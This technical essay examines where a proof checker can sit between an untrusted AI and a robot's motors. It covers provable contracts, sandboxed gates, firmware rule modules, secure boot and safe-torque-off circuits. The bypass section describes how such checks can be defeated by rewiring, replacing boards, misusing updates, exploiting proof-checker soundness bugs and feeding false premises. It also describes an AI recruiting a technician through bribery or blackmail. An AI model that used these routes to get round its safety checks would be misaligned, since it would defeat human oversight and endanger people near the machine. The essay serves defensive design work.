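# Where to Place a Proof Check Between an AI and a Motor, and How to Protect It from Physical Bypass

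## From plan to motion: the actuation chain and what a proof check does

A proof-gated device is a machine that moves only when a command comes with a machine-checkable proof that the motion obeys a safety rule. A small program or circuit, called the checker, reads the proof and passes or blocks the command. The device might be a robot arm, a drone or a DNA synthesiser, and the commands may come from an AI that nobody has good reason to trust. If the checker is sound, nobody needs to trust the AI, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it.

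A motor turns whenever the right current flows through its windings, whether or not anything has checked a proof. The AI's decisions reach the motor through a sequence of parts called the actuation chain: planning software, controller firmware, motor driver, power electronics and the motor itself. The checker has to sit somewhere along this chain, and most of the design problem comes from two facts. Anyone who can drive the motor from a point beyond the checker doesn't need a proof, and a checker very close to the motor may have too little information to judge whether a motion is safe.

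### Provable contracts

*Provably Safe Systems* (2023), by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, sets out the proposal in its present form. Tegmark is a physicist at MIT, and Omohundro founded Beneficial AI Research, which works on AI safety. The paper's central term is "provable contract", which means secure hardware that checks whether an action complies with a formal specification before the action takes place. A formal specification is a rule written in mathematical language precise enough for a program to test.

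Their main text defines provably compliant hardware as physical hardware governed by a provable contract. Their glossary has a stricter definition, hardware that provably meets certain formal specifications, with examples such as a lock that opens only for the correct key and an aircraft that will not fly into buildings. A robot arm with a proof checker in its controller meets the first definition even if nobody has proved anything about its wiring, housing or transistors. Tegmark (2023) made clear in his December talk *Provably Safe AI* that he meant the stricter version, in which the laws of physics rule out harm.

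Omohundro's *Regulating AGI* later gave the operating rule that the contract executes an action if and only if its proof passes. Executing every action that passes keeps the machine useful, and blocking all others keeps it safe. Every bypass is an attempt to execute an action without a passing proof.

### Why checking is easier than finding

Finding a proof is a search through strings of symbols. An alphabet of k symbols gives kⁿ strings of length n, so there are soon too many candidates for any computer to search. Checking a proof means reading one string and confirming that each step follows. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a verifier for Metamath, a language for formal proofs, that takes about 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. It can be so short because every Metamath proof includes every step, and each step only applies an axiom or an earlier result,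 according to the Metamath user guide. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies the same split to software agents that spend money and book hotels, with the untrusted agent searching for a proof and a trusted program checking it.

A toy case shows what this looks like for a robot. Suppose a person works on one side of a flat boundary and the gripper must stay on the other. Every gripper position x then has to satisfy a·x ≤ b, where the vector a points towards the person and the number b fixes where the boundary lies. The plan moves the gripper in a straight line from p₀ to p₁, so at a fraction t of the way it is at (1 − t)p₀ + t·p₁, and

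a·x = (1 − t)(a·p₀) + t(a·p₁).

The right-hand side is a weighted average of two numbers, so if neither exceeds b, the average cannot exceed b. By confirming two comparisons and a line of algebra, the checker covers every point in between. The planner had the harder job of finding waypoints that reach the target without crossing the boundary. A real proof would also have to account for the elbow, the load and the stopping distance, which would make it longer but would not change the division of labour. The person's location enters the proof only as a premise, through a and b. If that premise is false, the arm can hit someone even though the proof is valid.

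Small checkers also contain mistakes. Lean, another proof language, relies on a core checker, or kernel, of about 5,000 lines of C++, according to *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026). In July 2026, the release notes of Lean (2026) reported a flaw that let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, even a false one. Specialists call this a soundness bug. One such bug is enough to make the kernel's approval unreliable because, as *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) explains, every other statement follows from a single proof of a falsehood. A separate checker, nanoda, did not share the flaw, but Ramana Kumar, who discovered the flaw, showed that one proof could exploit both the kernel's bug and an unrelated bug in nanoda.

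The September 2026 release of Lean fixed three more soundness bugs found through adversarial testing with AI. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent built two exploits from one of them. It lists three remedies: a second independent verifier, a proof that the kernel is correct, or a kernel small enough for people to check. A motor's checker may face an AI that can search for such flaws, which is a reason to prefer a checker closer in size to Metamath's few hundred lines than to Lean's five thousand, even though the proofs would be longer.

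### One command, four positions

When a robot arm has to lift a cup from a table to a shelf, planning software turns the task into a path. The planner uses a model of the surroundings, including the table, the shelf and perhaps a person, and outputs a few waypoints or the coefficients of a smooth curve. For ordinary work it runs once per task or a few times a second, but it can run faster. The planner in *Becoming a Fruit Ninja* (2026), which makes a Franka FR3 arm intercept objects in flight, issues a new target fifty times a second. Each plan takes about 20 milliseconds to compute, and without a correction for that delay the success rate dropped to nearly zero. A proof check here would add its own delay, which the correction would also have to include.

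Controller firmware turns the path into targets for each joint, typically 100 to 1,000 times a second, the range that *Safe, Fluent and Acceptable Motion Generation and Execution for Human--Robot Interaction* (2026) gives for factory robots. It follows the plan and does not re-plan. The data at this stage no longer describe the cup or the shelf, only an angle for each joint and often a speed. In *Self-Building Labs* (2026), which drove an ordinary xArm5 with 100 joint commands a second, the software tested for collisions while planning, in a simulated copy of the workspace. The program that executed the motion tested only joint limits. A check also has less time at this stage. *Biconvex Optimization for Smooth Minimum-Time Trajectories around Convex Obstacles* (2026) describes Franka arms that receive 400 joint positions a second, with a watchdog that sets the commanded velocity to zero if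 the stream stalls for 10 milliseconds, so a checker that held commands back for longer than that would stop the arm.

The motor driver turns joint targets into torque and current. Morgan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *AthenaZero*, give the details for a two-armed robot that throws and catches baseballs. There a program on a host computer does the work of the controller firmware. A thousand times a second it sends each driver five numbers: a target position, a target velocity, a feedforward torque, and two gains that set how hard the driver corrects errors. The driver then computes

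τ = τ_ff + k_p(q_d − q) + k_d(v_d − v)

The motor controller computes the torque τ = k_p(q_d − q) + k_d(v_d − v) + τ_ff 4,000 times a second, where q_d and v_d are the target position and velocity, q and v the measured ones, τ_ff the feedforward torque, and k_p and k_d the gains. It divides τ by a motor constant to get a current, which it regulates 16,000 times a second. When both gains are zero, the target position has no effect and the feedforward torque alone moves the joint. A checker on the command link therefore has to read all five commanded values: q_d, v_d, τ_ff, k_p and k_d.

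Power electronics produce the current. In a common three-phase drive, six transistors connect the motor's windings to the supply and disconnect them, usually several thousand to tens of thousands of times a second. The fraction of time each transistor conducts sets the average voltage. The signal at a transistor's gate is only on or off, so it doesn't include an angle, a speed or a person's location.

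| Position | Data that passes | Typical rate per second | Time between updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning software | Waypoints or curve coefficients, with a model of the surroundings at hand | A few; up to about 50 in fast tasks | 20 ms or more |
| Controller firmware | Joint angles and speeds, sometimes torques and gains | 100 to 1,000 | 1 to 10 ms |
| Motor driver | Torque and current targets, measured position and current | 4,000 to 16,000 in AthenaZero | 0.06 to 0.25 ms |
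| Power electronics | On/off signals for each transistor | Several thousand to tens of thousands | About 0.2 ms or less |

The last column shows the time a checker would have if every update needed its own proof. One proof for a whole movement would allow more time, but something would then have to confirm that the updates match the movement in the proof. On AthenaZero's figures, a two-second lift from a single plan involves 2,000 sets of joint targets and 32,000 corrections to the current in each motor.

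### Three demands on the checker

Computer security had to judge gatekeepers of this kind long before anyone proposed to put one in front of a motor. In 1972 a panel working for the US Air Force asked how one computer could serve users with different security clearances when any of them might be hostile. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, answered with the reference monitor, a mechanism that tests every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. It has to meet three demands:

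1. Nobody can alter it.
2. The system always invokes it, with no exceptions.
3. It is small enough that people can analyse and test it completely.

These requirements apply to a proof checker at any position. Anderson showed how a real system fails them. The Honeywell 635 computer had a hardware register that confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs read and wrote files by calling the operating system, most of which ran with that confinement suspended, so the check was not always in force. The operating system could not serve as the monitor either, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large to verify. It was also not tamperproof, since several penetration exercises had already succeeded against it.

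Anderson wrote in the study that if the monitor is off for some group of programs, those programs count as part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standard. In an actuation chain, every part between the checker and the motor has this status, since it can cause motion without a check. If the checker is in planning software, the designer has to protect the firmware, the driver, the power electronics and the cables between them. Moving the checker to the transistor gates leaves little beyond it except the transistors, the wiring and the motor.

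Anderson's monitor guards against hostile programs, and his study assumes that existing measures such as locked rooms provide the physical protection. A robot arm in a customer's workshop has no locked room around it, so the first demand is much harder to meet than it was for an Air Force computer. Anderson also thought that security added to a finished system was unlikely to work, which counts against fitting a checker to an arm already on the market.

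### Who might get round it, and how

A design has to withstand three adversaries, who differ mainly in their access. The owner has the device indefinitely and in private, and can open it, hold its administrator passwords, and buy a second unit to practise on. Omohundro concedes that devices an adversary physically possesses are much harder to secure than machines in a guarded data centre.

A technician has less time but is better equipped, with service software, spare parts and manuals, and has a legitimate reason to open the housing. A technician's dishonest work also looks the same as honest work. Anderson earlier raised this concern about software, since an outside firm that maintains a system can leave a hidden way in.

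An AI with no body can directly control only the checker's inputs. It writes the commands and proofs, and it can try again after each rejection. For physical access, it has to work through people. Tegmark and Omohundro expect advanced AI to be able to influence people by persuasion, bribery or blackmail, and a misleading work order might also work. An AI that recruits a technician gains the use of the technician's tools, and it may supply engineering knowledge that the technician lacks.

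A bypass is any way of making the device act without an accepted proof. There are four kinds, and a defence against one may not work against another.

**Rewiring** routes a signal or current around the checker. The checker still works, but the motor no longer depends on it, so the second demand fails.

**Replacing** means swapping the checker, or a part further down the chain, for one that acts without a proof. Installing a new motor driver that obeys any command defeats a checker in the firmware, even if the firmware is unchanged.

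**Reconfiguring** requires no new parts because the adversary uses the device's own means of change, such as a firmware update, a service mode or an edit to the safety rule. Without any such means, the device's faults could never be repaired, so the designer has to decide who may use them. Tegmark and Omohundro propose a second layer for this, the provable meta-contract, which governs changes to other contracts, for instance by requiring a vote.

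**Deceiving** the checker means getting it to approve a motion it should have blocked, without changing any part or setting. The proof may exploit a soundness bug, or it may be valid but prove the wrong thing. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that on 34 of 71 tasks, Lean accepted work from a group of AI agents that used a shortcut in a definition instead of a real proof. The proof may also start from false premises. Tegmark and Omohundro note that someone could hack a single camera and alter its video, and they suggest comparing several sensors for consistency. Anderson's requirements do not cover this last case, because a checker can be unalterable, always invoked and fully verified, and still approve a motion towards a person missing from the video.

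## Placing the check in planning software or controller firmware

A checker can run in planning software or controller firmware without any redesign of the electronics, and researchers have built software gates that suit each position. A checker in the planner can use a model of the room and usually has 20 milliseconds or more per decision, while one in the firmware has only joint angles to work with and 1 to 10 milliseconds. In both positions, the motor driver, the power electronics and at least one cable are downstream of the checker.

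### The Airlock, step by step

*Proof-Carrying Contracts*, by Ciliberto and colleagues, gives a detailed design for a check on plans. Its steps for a payment or a hotel booking also fit a request such as "move the gripper from p₀ to p₁". The gate is a program called the Airlock, which confines the AI to a sandbox and keeps the tools outside it. The contract contains a clause C, a condition on the recorded state that must hold at every instant. It also contains a model of each tool, D(i, s, s′), which lists every state s′ that may occur while the tool runs with input i from state s.

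Each request goes through five steps:

1. The Airlock reads the state and publishes the part that the AI may see, called the view.
2. The AI chooses a tool and an input, and writes a proof to go with them.
3. The Airlock itself writes the statement that needs proof, called the obligation, using the contract, the tool's model and the view.
4. A small checker tests whether the proof establishes that statement.
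5. If it does, the Airlock runs the tool once with the same input. If not, nothing runs, and the AI receives an error message and may try again.

The obligation has two parts, and both must hold in every compliant state s that fits the view:

∃s′ D(i, s, s′)  and  ∀s′ (D(i, s, s′) ⇒ C(s′)).

The right-hand part is the safety condition, which requires every outcome that the model allows to satisfy the clause. The left-hand part rules out inputs for which the model lists no outcome at all, such as a joint angle outside the range it covers. Without it, "every outcome is safe" would be trivially true for those inputs, and the arm would move with no guarantee. The words "every compliant state that fits the view" require the proof to hold whatever the hidden facts are. For example, if the cameras cannot see behind a cabinet, the proof must hold whether or not a person is standing there.

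The Airlock writes the statement because an AI that wrote its own could cheat by defining a notation that turns the obligation into "True" and then submitting a valid proof of that. Ciliberto and colleagues prevent this by building the statement directly in the checker's internal language, where the AI's notation has no effect.

A simpler gate would skip proofs and apply a fixed rule to each request, but such a rule can reject safe requests. In the paper's travel example, a family has 2,000 euros for three nights in hotels. A cap of 600 euros a night keeps them within budget, but it also rules out a stay with one night at 900 and two at 500, which would cost only 1,900. Similarly, a speed limit near people also slows an arm that is moving away from them. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that no safe gate using the same view and models can admit a request whose obligation is false. Proofs therefore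 allow the widest choice of safe movements, as long as the AI can find the proofs.

### A room that changes while the AI writes its proof

A person can walk several steps while the AI prepares a proof. Meanwhile, the Airlock repeatedly runs a control routine that waits, corrects the state or ends the contract. Each request includes a number n, and its proof must remain valid after up to n further control steps. If the proof passes after more than n steps, the Airlock does not run the request.

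For a robot arm, this delay turns into distance. Take the flat boundary a·x ≤ b that separates the gripper from a person, with a of length 1. Suppose that the person approaches at no more than v metres a second, a control step lasts p seconds and the movement takes T seconds. The boundary can then shift by at most v(np + T) before the movement ends, so it is enough for the proof to show that

a·x ≤ b − v(np + T)

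at every point on the gripper's path. With v = 1.6, p = 0.02 and T = 0.5, a proof that is ready within ten control steps needs a margin of 1.12 metres. A proof that takes two seconds needs 100 steps and a margin of 4 metres, which is longer than the reach of most arms. Ciliberto and colleagues expect requests to take seconds to prepare, which is harmless for a hotel booking. A robot's designer would have to prove most of the geometry in advance and leave only a short calculation for each movement.

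The Airlock waits for a tool to finish before it runs the control routine again, so if a two-second movement is a single request, the routine cannot stop the arm halfway. The designer can divide the movement into short requests, each with its own proof, or build a stopping routine into the tool.

Stopping also needs room. In the paper's cloud-computing example, the contract always holds back enough money to pay for jobs that are still running while the control routine shuts them down. The counterpart for an arm is its stopping distance. A gripper that approaches the boundary at speed u and can slow down at a rate α travels u²/(2α) before it stops, so the clause should be

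a·x + u²/(2α) ≤ b.

For an arm moving at 1 metre per second and decelerating at 5 metres per second squared, this reserves 10 centimetres. Without the reserve, the arm could comply with the clause until a collision was unavoidable.

### When the tool is a motor on a cable

The Airlock's guarantee depends on the tool's model covering everything the tool does. For a motor, that includes the behaviour of the firmware, the motor driver and the arm. The proof that a straight path stays on the safe side of a boundary only applies if the gripper follows a straight path. Firmware may instead interpolate between joint angles, which moves the gripper along a curve. Suppose a one-metre link turns from 30 degrees on one side of the direction towards the person to 30 degrees on the other. The gripper reaches 0.87 metres towards the person at both ends of the turn, but a full metre halfway through. If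 the boundary is at 0.9 metres, both endpoints pass the check, but the gripper crosses the boundary by 10 centimetres.

With a planning-level checker, the designer therefore has to trust the checker, the Airlock's main program, the operating system that separates them from the AI, and the perception software that locates people. The firmware and the driver's own software also have to behave as the model describes.

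Ciliberto and colleagues isolate the AI by running it in a container or a small virtual machine, with no access to the Airlock's files, memory or credentials. It has no network connection except to the company that hosts its model, if the contract allows that. The AI can therefore affect the world only through requests that the Airlock runs.

Isolation does not restrict other people, as the paper acknowledges. To restrict them, the design relies on custody, which means controlling access to the resource itself. Only the Airlock holds the payment account's credentials, and the payment provider rejects any instruction without them. An owner who wanted to spend the money without a proof would first have to get those credentials.

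An ordinary motor driver has no equivalent of the payment provider's check. It acts on any correctly formatted command that arrives on its cable, so someone who plugs in a different controller can move the arm. The Airlock then no longer controls the motor, even though the sandbox and the checker still work correctly.

The designer cannot fix this by rewriting the contract. If the model of every tool allowed for a stranger moving the arm at any moment, some of those movements would break the safety clause, so no request would have a valid proof and the AI could never move the arm. If the model leaves the stranger out, the Airlock's record may show a stationary arm while the real one is swinging. Ciliberto and colleagues work through both cases and add that detecting the intrusion later cannot restore a guarantee meant to hold at every instant. Custody of a motor needs a part at the far end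 of the cable that rejects commands from unknown senders, for instance by pairing the controller with the driver.

### One gate for plans and another for commands

Some hazards can be detected only in the plan and others only during the movement. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, therefore propose two gates for robots that run on foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data. A "decision gate" checks each plan and can reject it, request another or ask the user what they meant. An "action gate" checks low-level commands and can change them before they reach the motors. A filter on joint commands cannot detect that handing someone a knife is dangerous in a particular situation, and a sensible plan can become unsafe if the arm drifts off course or touches something unexpected.

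Their main example is a household robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A fixed rule against hot objects near children would reject the plan and leave the robot standing there with the pan. In their design, the monitoring software instead marks a region around the child that the robot has to avoid. Its radius might be 1 metre for a hot pan and 0.3 metres for an ordinary collision risk. The decision gate lets the robot continue if the action gate can maintain that distance, and the robot slows down and puts the pan somewhere farther away.

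This thought experiment comes from a position paper and has no measurements behind it, but it exposes a weakness in simple proof gates. Blocking a command can be unsafe, so the designer has to decide what the arm should do after a rejection. The example also shows how to make a vague hazard checkable, by replacing "danger to a child", which a proof cannot refer to, with a one-metre region.

Kim and colleagues expect the decision gate to use foundation models for some judgements. Such a model may share training data with the AI it monitors, and therefore make the same mistakes. It may also be slow, in which case the action gate would have to make cautious adjustments until the decision arrives. A proof checker does not share the AI's mistakes, although a model that draws the region around the child might.

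Two gates also offer a way to use one proof for a whole movement. The planner's checker can approve a path, and the firmware can confirm that the arm stays close to it. Suppose that the firmware keeps each joint within δ radians of the approved path, and that joint j is never more than r_j metres from the gripper. The gripper then stays within

δ(r₁ + r₂ + … + r₆)

metres of its approved position on a six-jointed arm. If every r_j is 0.8 metres and δ is 0.002, the limit is just under one centimetre. The proof has to leave that much extra room, and the firmware has to make only six subtractions and comparisons per update, which take far less than a millisecond.

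The firmware should compare both the measured and the commanded angles with the approved path, since a torque command alone can move a joint on a robot like AthenaZero. The planner's checker should also sign the path when it approves it, and the firmware should verify the signature before the movement starts to make sure nobody has replaced the path.

Under Kim and colleagues' definition, a guardrail must be impossible to bypass. An action gate in firmware meets that definition only while the motor driver takes commands from that firmware alone.

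### A rule module at the actuator ports

If the check runs in the controller firmware, the designer does not have to trust the planner, because even a hostile planner can only send commands for the checker to test. *Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes such a design, with a self-driving car as the example. The AI runs on one computer, and a separate controller connects to the steering, motors and brakes. Every command from the AI goes to a program on the controller called the rule enforcement module.

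The module applies rules that people have written in advance, as Boolean expressions, decision trees or finite state machines, rather than checking proofs. It can correct commands as well as block them. For example, one rule sets the steering angle to the maximum for the car's current speed if the AI requests a larger one. Such rules have no recursion or randomness, so the module can evaluate them quickly and engineers can analyse them exhaustively. The drawback, as in the hotel example, is that a fixed rule rejects or alters some commands that would have been safe.

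The car's controller also has its own connections to the cameras, radar and GPS. A controller that receives only joint angles can enforce a robot arm's joint and speed limits, but it cannot detect that someone has stepped up to the arm. Direct sensor connections let it do so without relying on the AI's description of the scene. But finding a person's position in a camera image takes perception software, which then has to run on the controller and must also be trusted.

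Wang and colleagues tested the module by having the language model GPT-4o-mini find routes across small grids with blocked squares, using ten random maps of each size and ten attempts per map. Alone, the model succeeded 90% of the time on 3×3 grids, 70% on 5×5 and 10% on 7×7. When the module rejected illegal steps and returned a description of the error, the model succeeded every time. This shows that feedback from a gate can help a weak planner finish its task, but the test included no moving people, momentum or attacker.

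Their bypass experiment is closer to the problem of a hostile AI. On Linux, a program reaches a device by opening a special file. The researchers added a restriction to the operating system's core so that only the rule module could open the actuator's file. When a malicious process tried to open it, the system blocked and logged the attempt. The restriction applies even to a process with full administrator rights.

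That result covers only one route, from one program to one device file on the same computer. The rule identifies the device by file name and the module by process number, so it is only as reliable as the operating system that manages both. Linux is also far larger than the operating system that Anderson judged too big to verify.

Wang and colleagues assume that the AI can attack only through software and networks, which excludes physical attacks such as a robot soldering the actuators' control circuits to the AI's output. They also give a formal proof that every command leaving the module is acceptable, whatever the AI sends. The proof represents commands, rules, vehicle states, programs and cryptographic keys but not wiring, so it would still hold if someone bypassed the module by connecting the motor to another controller.

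The exclusion is reasonable for the paper's adversary, an AI on a remote server, but it leaves out the owner, the technician and anyone the AI recruits.

### How much of the firmware can engineers prove correct?

A firmware checker is useful only if its code does what its designer intended. Mistakes can enter at several points between a written safety rule and a running program, and different tools deal with the mistakes at each point.

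*ModelPlex* and *VeriPhy* start from a mathematical model of a machine and an existing proof that the model is safe. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains how they fit together. ModelPlex derives tests, called monitors, from the model. One monitor tests whether the model permits the controller's chosen command, and another tests whether the machine is behaving as the model predicts. The second is a valuable addition to a proof checker because it can reveal a slipping gripper or a heavier load than the proof assumed.

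ModelPlex states these tests in exact real arithmetic, which ordinary processors cannot perform. VeriPhy converts them into tests that a computer can run safely and passes them to the compiler for CakeML, a programming language. That compiler has a machine-checked proof of correctness and produces machine code for Intel and ARM processors. In the textbook example of a bouncing ball, a proof covers every step from the model to the machine code.

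The conversion matters partly because computers round numbers. If the computed value of a·x may be wrong by up to e, a test of a·x ≤ b can pass when the true value is slightly above b, so the program should test whether a·x ≤ b − e. *A Verified Certificate Checker for Finite-Precision Error Bounds in Coq and HOL4* (2017) describes a program that checks claimed limits on this kind of error. It ran slowly inside a proof assistant, which is software for writing formal proofs, so its developers used CakeML to turn it into a verified stand-alone program.

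*Dandelion* (2022) shows how slow a proof check can be. It checks approximations of standard mathematical functions, such as the sines and cosines that convert joint angles into positions. It used exact fractions, some of which grew so large that a single multiplication inside the proof assistant took up to six hours. Compiling the calculation with CakeML fixed this. A firmware designer with one millisecond per command should do such calculations before the robot leaves the factory and keep only a few comparisons to make while it runs. Dandelion's compiled checker also reads its input through an unverified parser. In a robot, a hostile AI would write that input, so the parser would need as much scrutiny as the checker.

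Most firmware handles registers and device ports directly, and CakeML is not suited to that work. *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025) introduces a lower-level language that uses the later stages of CakeML's compiler. Its developers proved that the compiler preserves a program's meaning and that the compiled program's stack use stays within a calculated bound. *HELIX* (2026) compiles control systems to LLVM IR, an intermediate language, with a proof of correctness. The proof stops there, so the step from LLVM IR to machine code must still be trusted. *HyPLC* (2019) translates the programs of programmable logic controllers, the computers that run many factory machines, into a form that engineers can verify.

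Even with CakeML, the proof extends only to a mathematical description of the processor's instructions, so anyone who relies on the proof must also assume that the chip matches that description.

A related technique gives evidence that a particular program ran. De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues (2019), in *A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices*, designed it for very small processors such as the MSP430, which has about 64 kilobytes of addressable memory. A trusted computer sends the device a random number and asks it to run a specified piece of code. Extra hardware on the device watches the processor. It sets a flag to 1 when the code starts, and back to 0 if anything interrupts the run or alters the code or its result. The device then computes a keyed checksum:

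H = HMAC(KDF(K, random number), code, result, flag and memory addresses).

K is a secret key that only a protected routine can read, KDF derives a fresh key from it, and HMAC is a standard function for computing keyed checksums. The trusted computer also knows K, so it can compute what H should be after an uninterrupted run and compare that with the actual value. The random number prevents the device from reusing an old answer. The design needs little extra hardware, about 2% more registers and 12% more lookup tables, the basic logic elements of the programmable chip the researchers used.

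This "proof of execution" shows that the checker ran, but not whether the command was safe, and it arrives only after the run has finished. It could block a movement only if a later part, such as the motor driver, waited for a valid H before supplying current. The basic version also forbids interruptions, which is awkward for firmware that has to service a joint every millisecond. Like Wang and colleagues, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues exclude physical attacks. If someone has moved the motor's cable, the device can still produce a genuine proof that it ran its control code.

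### What secure boot and signed updates stop

A verified checker is no help if someone can overwrite it. Secure boot and signed updates are the usual protections, and Wang and colleagues use both.

Both depend on digital signatures. The developer runs the program through a hash function, which produces a short fingerprint that changes if even one byte of the program changes. The developer signs the fingerprint with a private key. The device holds the matching public key, which can verify signatures but cannot create them. Before loading the program, the device computes the fingerprint again and checks it against the signature.

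Secure boot applies this test in a chain. A small, protected component verifies the first program that runs at power-on, that program verifies the operating system, and the operating system verifies the checker. In the *Governable AI* design, a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module anchors the chain. If any of these programs has been changed, its signature test fails and start-up stops there.

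Signing protects rule updates made after the device leaves the factory. Wang and colleagues keep the private keys inside USB devices that never release them, and sign new rules on offline computers that can stay switched off between uses. The rule module checks each update's version number as well as its signature. The design can require several people to sign, for example any three of five. In the experiments, Linux refused to run an altered rule module or open an altered rule file.

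These measures work well against reconfiguration by an outsider or an AI. They do less against people who hold the keys, and nothing against someone who changes the hardware around the controller:

| Change | What happens |
|---|---|
| Someone edits the checker or its rules | The signature test fails and the controller does not load them |
| Someone sends a forged update | The signature test fails |
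| Someone sends an old signed update with weaker rules | The controller can reject it by its version number |
| The approved checker contains a flaw | The signature is valid, so the flawed checker runs |
| The key holders sign unsafe rules | The signature is valid, so the controller applies them |
| Someone replaces the controller board | The new board starts with its own software and needs no signature from the old one |
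| Someone moves the motor's cable to another controller | The original board starts correctly but no longer controls the motor |

The last two rows follow from where the signature test happens. Secure boot tests signatures on the board to control which programs that board will run. An ordinary motor driver receives only commands, not the test result, so it can't tell whether the commands came from approved software. A replacement board with no checker can therefore send identical commands.

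Replacing the board or moving a cable doesn't require breaking any cryptography. Replacing the board takes a compatible controller and the knowledge to configure it, both of which are part of normal repair work. Moving a cable can take even less skill if the machine uses standard connectors and the owner already has another controller that supports the driver's protocol. This would take longer on an arm with a proprietary protocol, because someone would first have to work out the commands, though an AI could help. Other owners of the same model can then reuse the result.

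## Placing the check in the motor driver or the power electronics

To prevent anything from driving the motor without passing the check, a designer has to put part of the check in the driver or between the driver and the motor. Many industrial drives already have a suitable circuit, which provides safe torque off, a standard function that stops the power electronics from producing torque whatever the software commands. The circuit can't check a proof itself, but a proof checker can control it.

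### From a torque target to switching pulses

In a typical servo motor, currents in three windings create a magnetic field that pushes on magnets in the rotor. Only the part of the current whose field is at right angles to the rotor's field produces torque. If i_q is that part and K is a constant of the motor, then

τ = K·i_q.

The driver repeats four steps, 16,000 times a second in AthenaZero:

1. It measures the winding currents and the rotor's angle, and calculates i_q.
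2. It compares i_q with the target, τ/K, and calculates winding voltages that will reduce the difference.
3. It converts each voltage v into a duty cycle d, the fraction of the time that the winding's upper transistor conducts.
4. It sends on/off signals to the gate drivers, small chips that supply the voltage needed to switch each transistor.

If V is the supply voltage and v is the target voltage measured from the supply's midpoint, then d = 1/2 + v/V. With a 48-volt supply and a target of 12 volts, d is 3/4. In a cycle of 62.5 microseconds, the upper transistor conducts for about 47 microseconds and the lower one for nearly all the rest.

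To keep the motor turning, the driver has to keep changing the three duty cycles as the rotor moves. Transistors that fail and stay on can't do this, so at worst they pull the rotor to a fixed angle, turning it by up to 180 degrees divided by the number of pole pairs (pairs of north and south poles on the rotor). For a motor with four pole pairs and a 100:1 gearbox, that is 45 degrees at the rotor but less than half a degree at the joint. Blocking the pulses is therefore a dependable way to prevent sustained motion.

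### How safe torque off blocks the pulses

Texas Instruments' *Implementing STO functionality with diagnostic and monitoring for industrial motor drives* (2019) shows six electronic ways to remove torque. Software can set the torque target to zero or stop generating pulses. Hardware can disable the gate drivers, disconnect the main supply, or cut either of the gate drivers' two low-voltage supplies. One powers the side of each driver that receives the signal, and the other powers the side that switches the transistor.

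The company's design gives each low-voltage supply its own input and its own switch. The motor can run only while both inputs carry 24 volts. If either drops to zero, the gate drivers lose power and the motor coasts to a stop. The drive's processor may keep generating pulses, but they no longer reach the transistors.

Either channel can stop the motor alone, so the function still works after a single fault. In another manufacturer's COMBIVERT drives, described in *Safety Function STO*, one channel disables the upper transistors and the other disables the lower ones. Current has to enter the motor through an upper transistor and leave through a lower one, so disabling either set stops the motor. Synapticon's *Safe Torque Off (STO) and Safe Brake Control (SBC)* adds that when zero volts is the stop command, a broken cable also stops the motor.

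Redundancy can hide a fault, because a channel stuck on causes no trouble until the other fails too. In an earlier reference design from Texas Instruments (2017), an external controller periodically tests both channels with one-millisecond pulses. The drive also signals an error if one input switches off and the other doesn't follow within a set time.

Texas Instruments measured response times of 2.8 milliseconds on one channel and 7.6 on the other. Even in the longer time, an arm moving at 1 metre per second travels less than 8 millimetres, but then it coasts. If friction slows it at only 1 metre per second squared, it travels another 50 centimetres, compared with 10 centimetres under the braking assumed earlier. A raised arm may also fall, so Synapticon's drives close a mechanical brake before removing torque from a vertical axis.

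IEC 61800-5-2, the international standard for safety functions in electric drives, limits how often such a circuit may fail. At SIL 3, the highest level it uses for drives, the circuit must average less than one dangerous failure per 10 million hours. This limit covers faults, so it can't be used to estimate how often a determined person would succeed in bypassing the circuit. The 2016 edition explicitly excludes security requirements. SIST's *Amendment 1* (2026), a draft circulated by the Slovenian standards institute, deletes that exclusion and refers to a separate IEC specification on the security of safety controls. The catalogue entry for IEC's *Adjustable speed electrical power drive systems* (2026) lists a consolidated edition that includes the amendment. A buyer should ask which edition a certificate refers to and what security work the manufacturer did beyond what that edition requires.

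### The same line as a proof gate

A device outside the drive usually triggers safe torque off. SEW-EURODRIVE's *STO safety concept* describes an external safety controller that removes the 24-volt signal when someone presses the emergency stop. A proof checker could control the same line, supplying 24 volts only while an accepted proof covers the current movement. The emergency stop would stay in series with the checker, so a person could still stop the arm regardless of the checker's output.

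Connecting the proof check to the motor driver's safe torque off input is the easiest way to add a deep gate to an existing arm, since the driver needs no change. But the signal can only allow or block torque. While it allows torque, the driver executes every command it receives, whether or not the proof covers it. If the proof covers a slow lift and the firmware then orders a fast swing, safe torque off won't stop the swing until something else detects the difference.

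The line is also unsuited to approving commands one at a time. According to Schneider Electric's *STO*, the drive inhibits a restart after each activation. A checker that cut the torque after every rejected command would stop the arm repeatedly and might drop its load. It makes more sense for the checker to request a controlled stop, in which the motor brakes the arm, and to remove the 24 volts once the arm is still or a time limit has passed. IEC 61800-5-2 defines this sequence as safe stop 1.

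A more serious weakness for a proof gate is that the drive can't distinguish the checker's steady 24 volts from the same voltage supplied by another source. Aerotech's *Safe Torque Off Input (STO)* allows up to 50 metres of wiring and warns that the drive does not check it for short circuits, so the external safety device has to detect them or the installer has to rule them out. Test pulses find accidental short circuits, but they don't prove who is supplying the voltage. If the adversary is an owner with access to the wiring, the drive needs a message that only the checker could have produced, and an ordinary safe torque off input can't receive one.

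### Why the stop should stay in hardware: Therac-25

Modern drives have fast processors, but dropping the separate circuit and relying on the driver's firmware to do the blocking is risky. The makers of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, similarly relied on software in place of hardware interlocks. Between 1985 and 1987, the machine gave massive overdoses to at least six patients, several of whom died.

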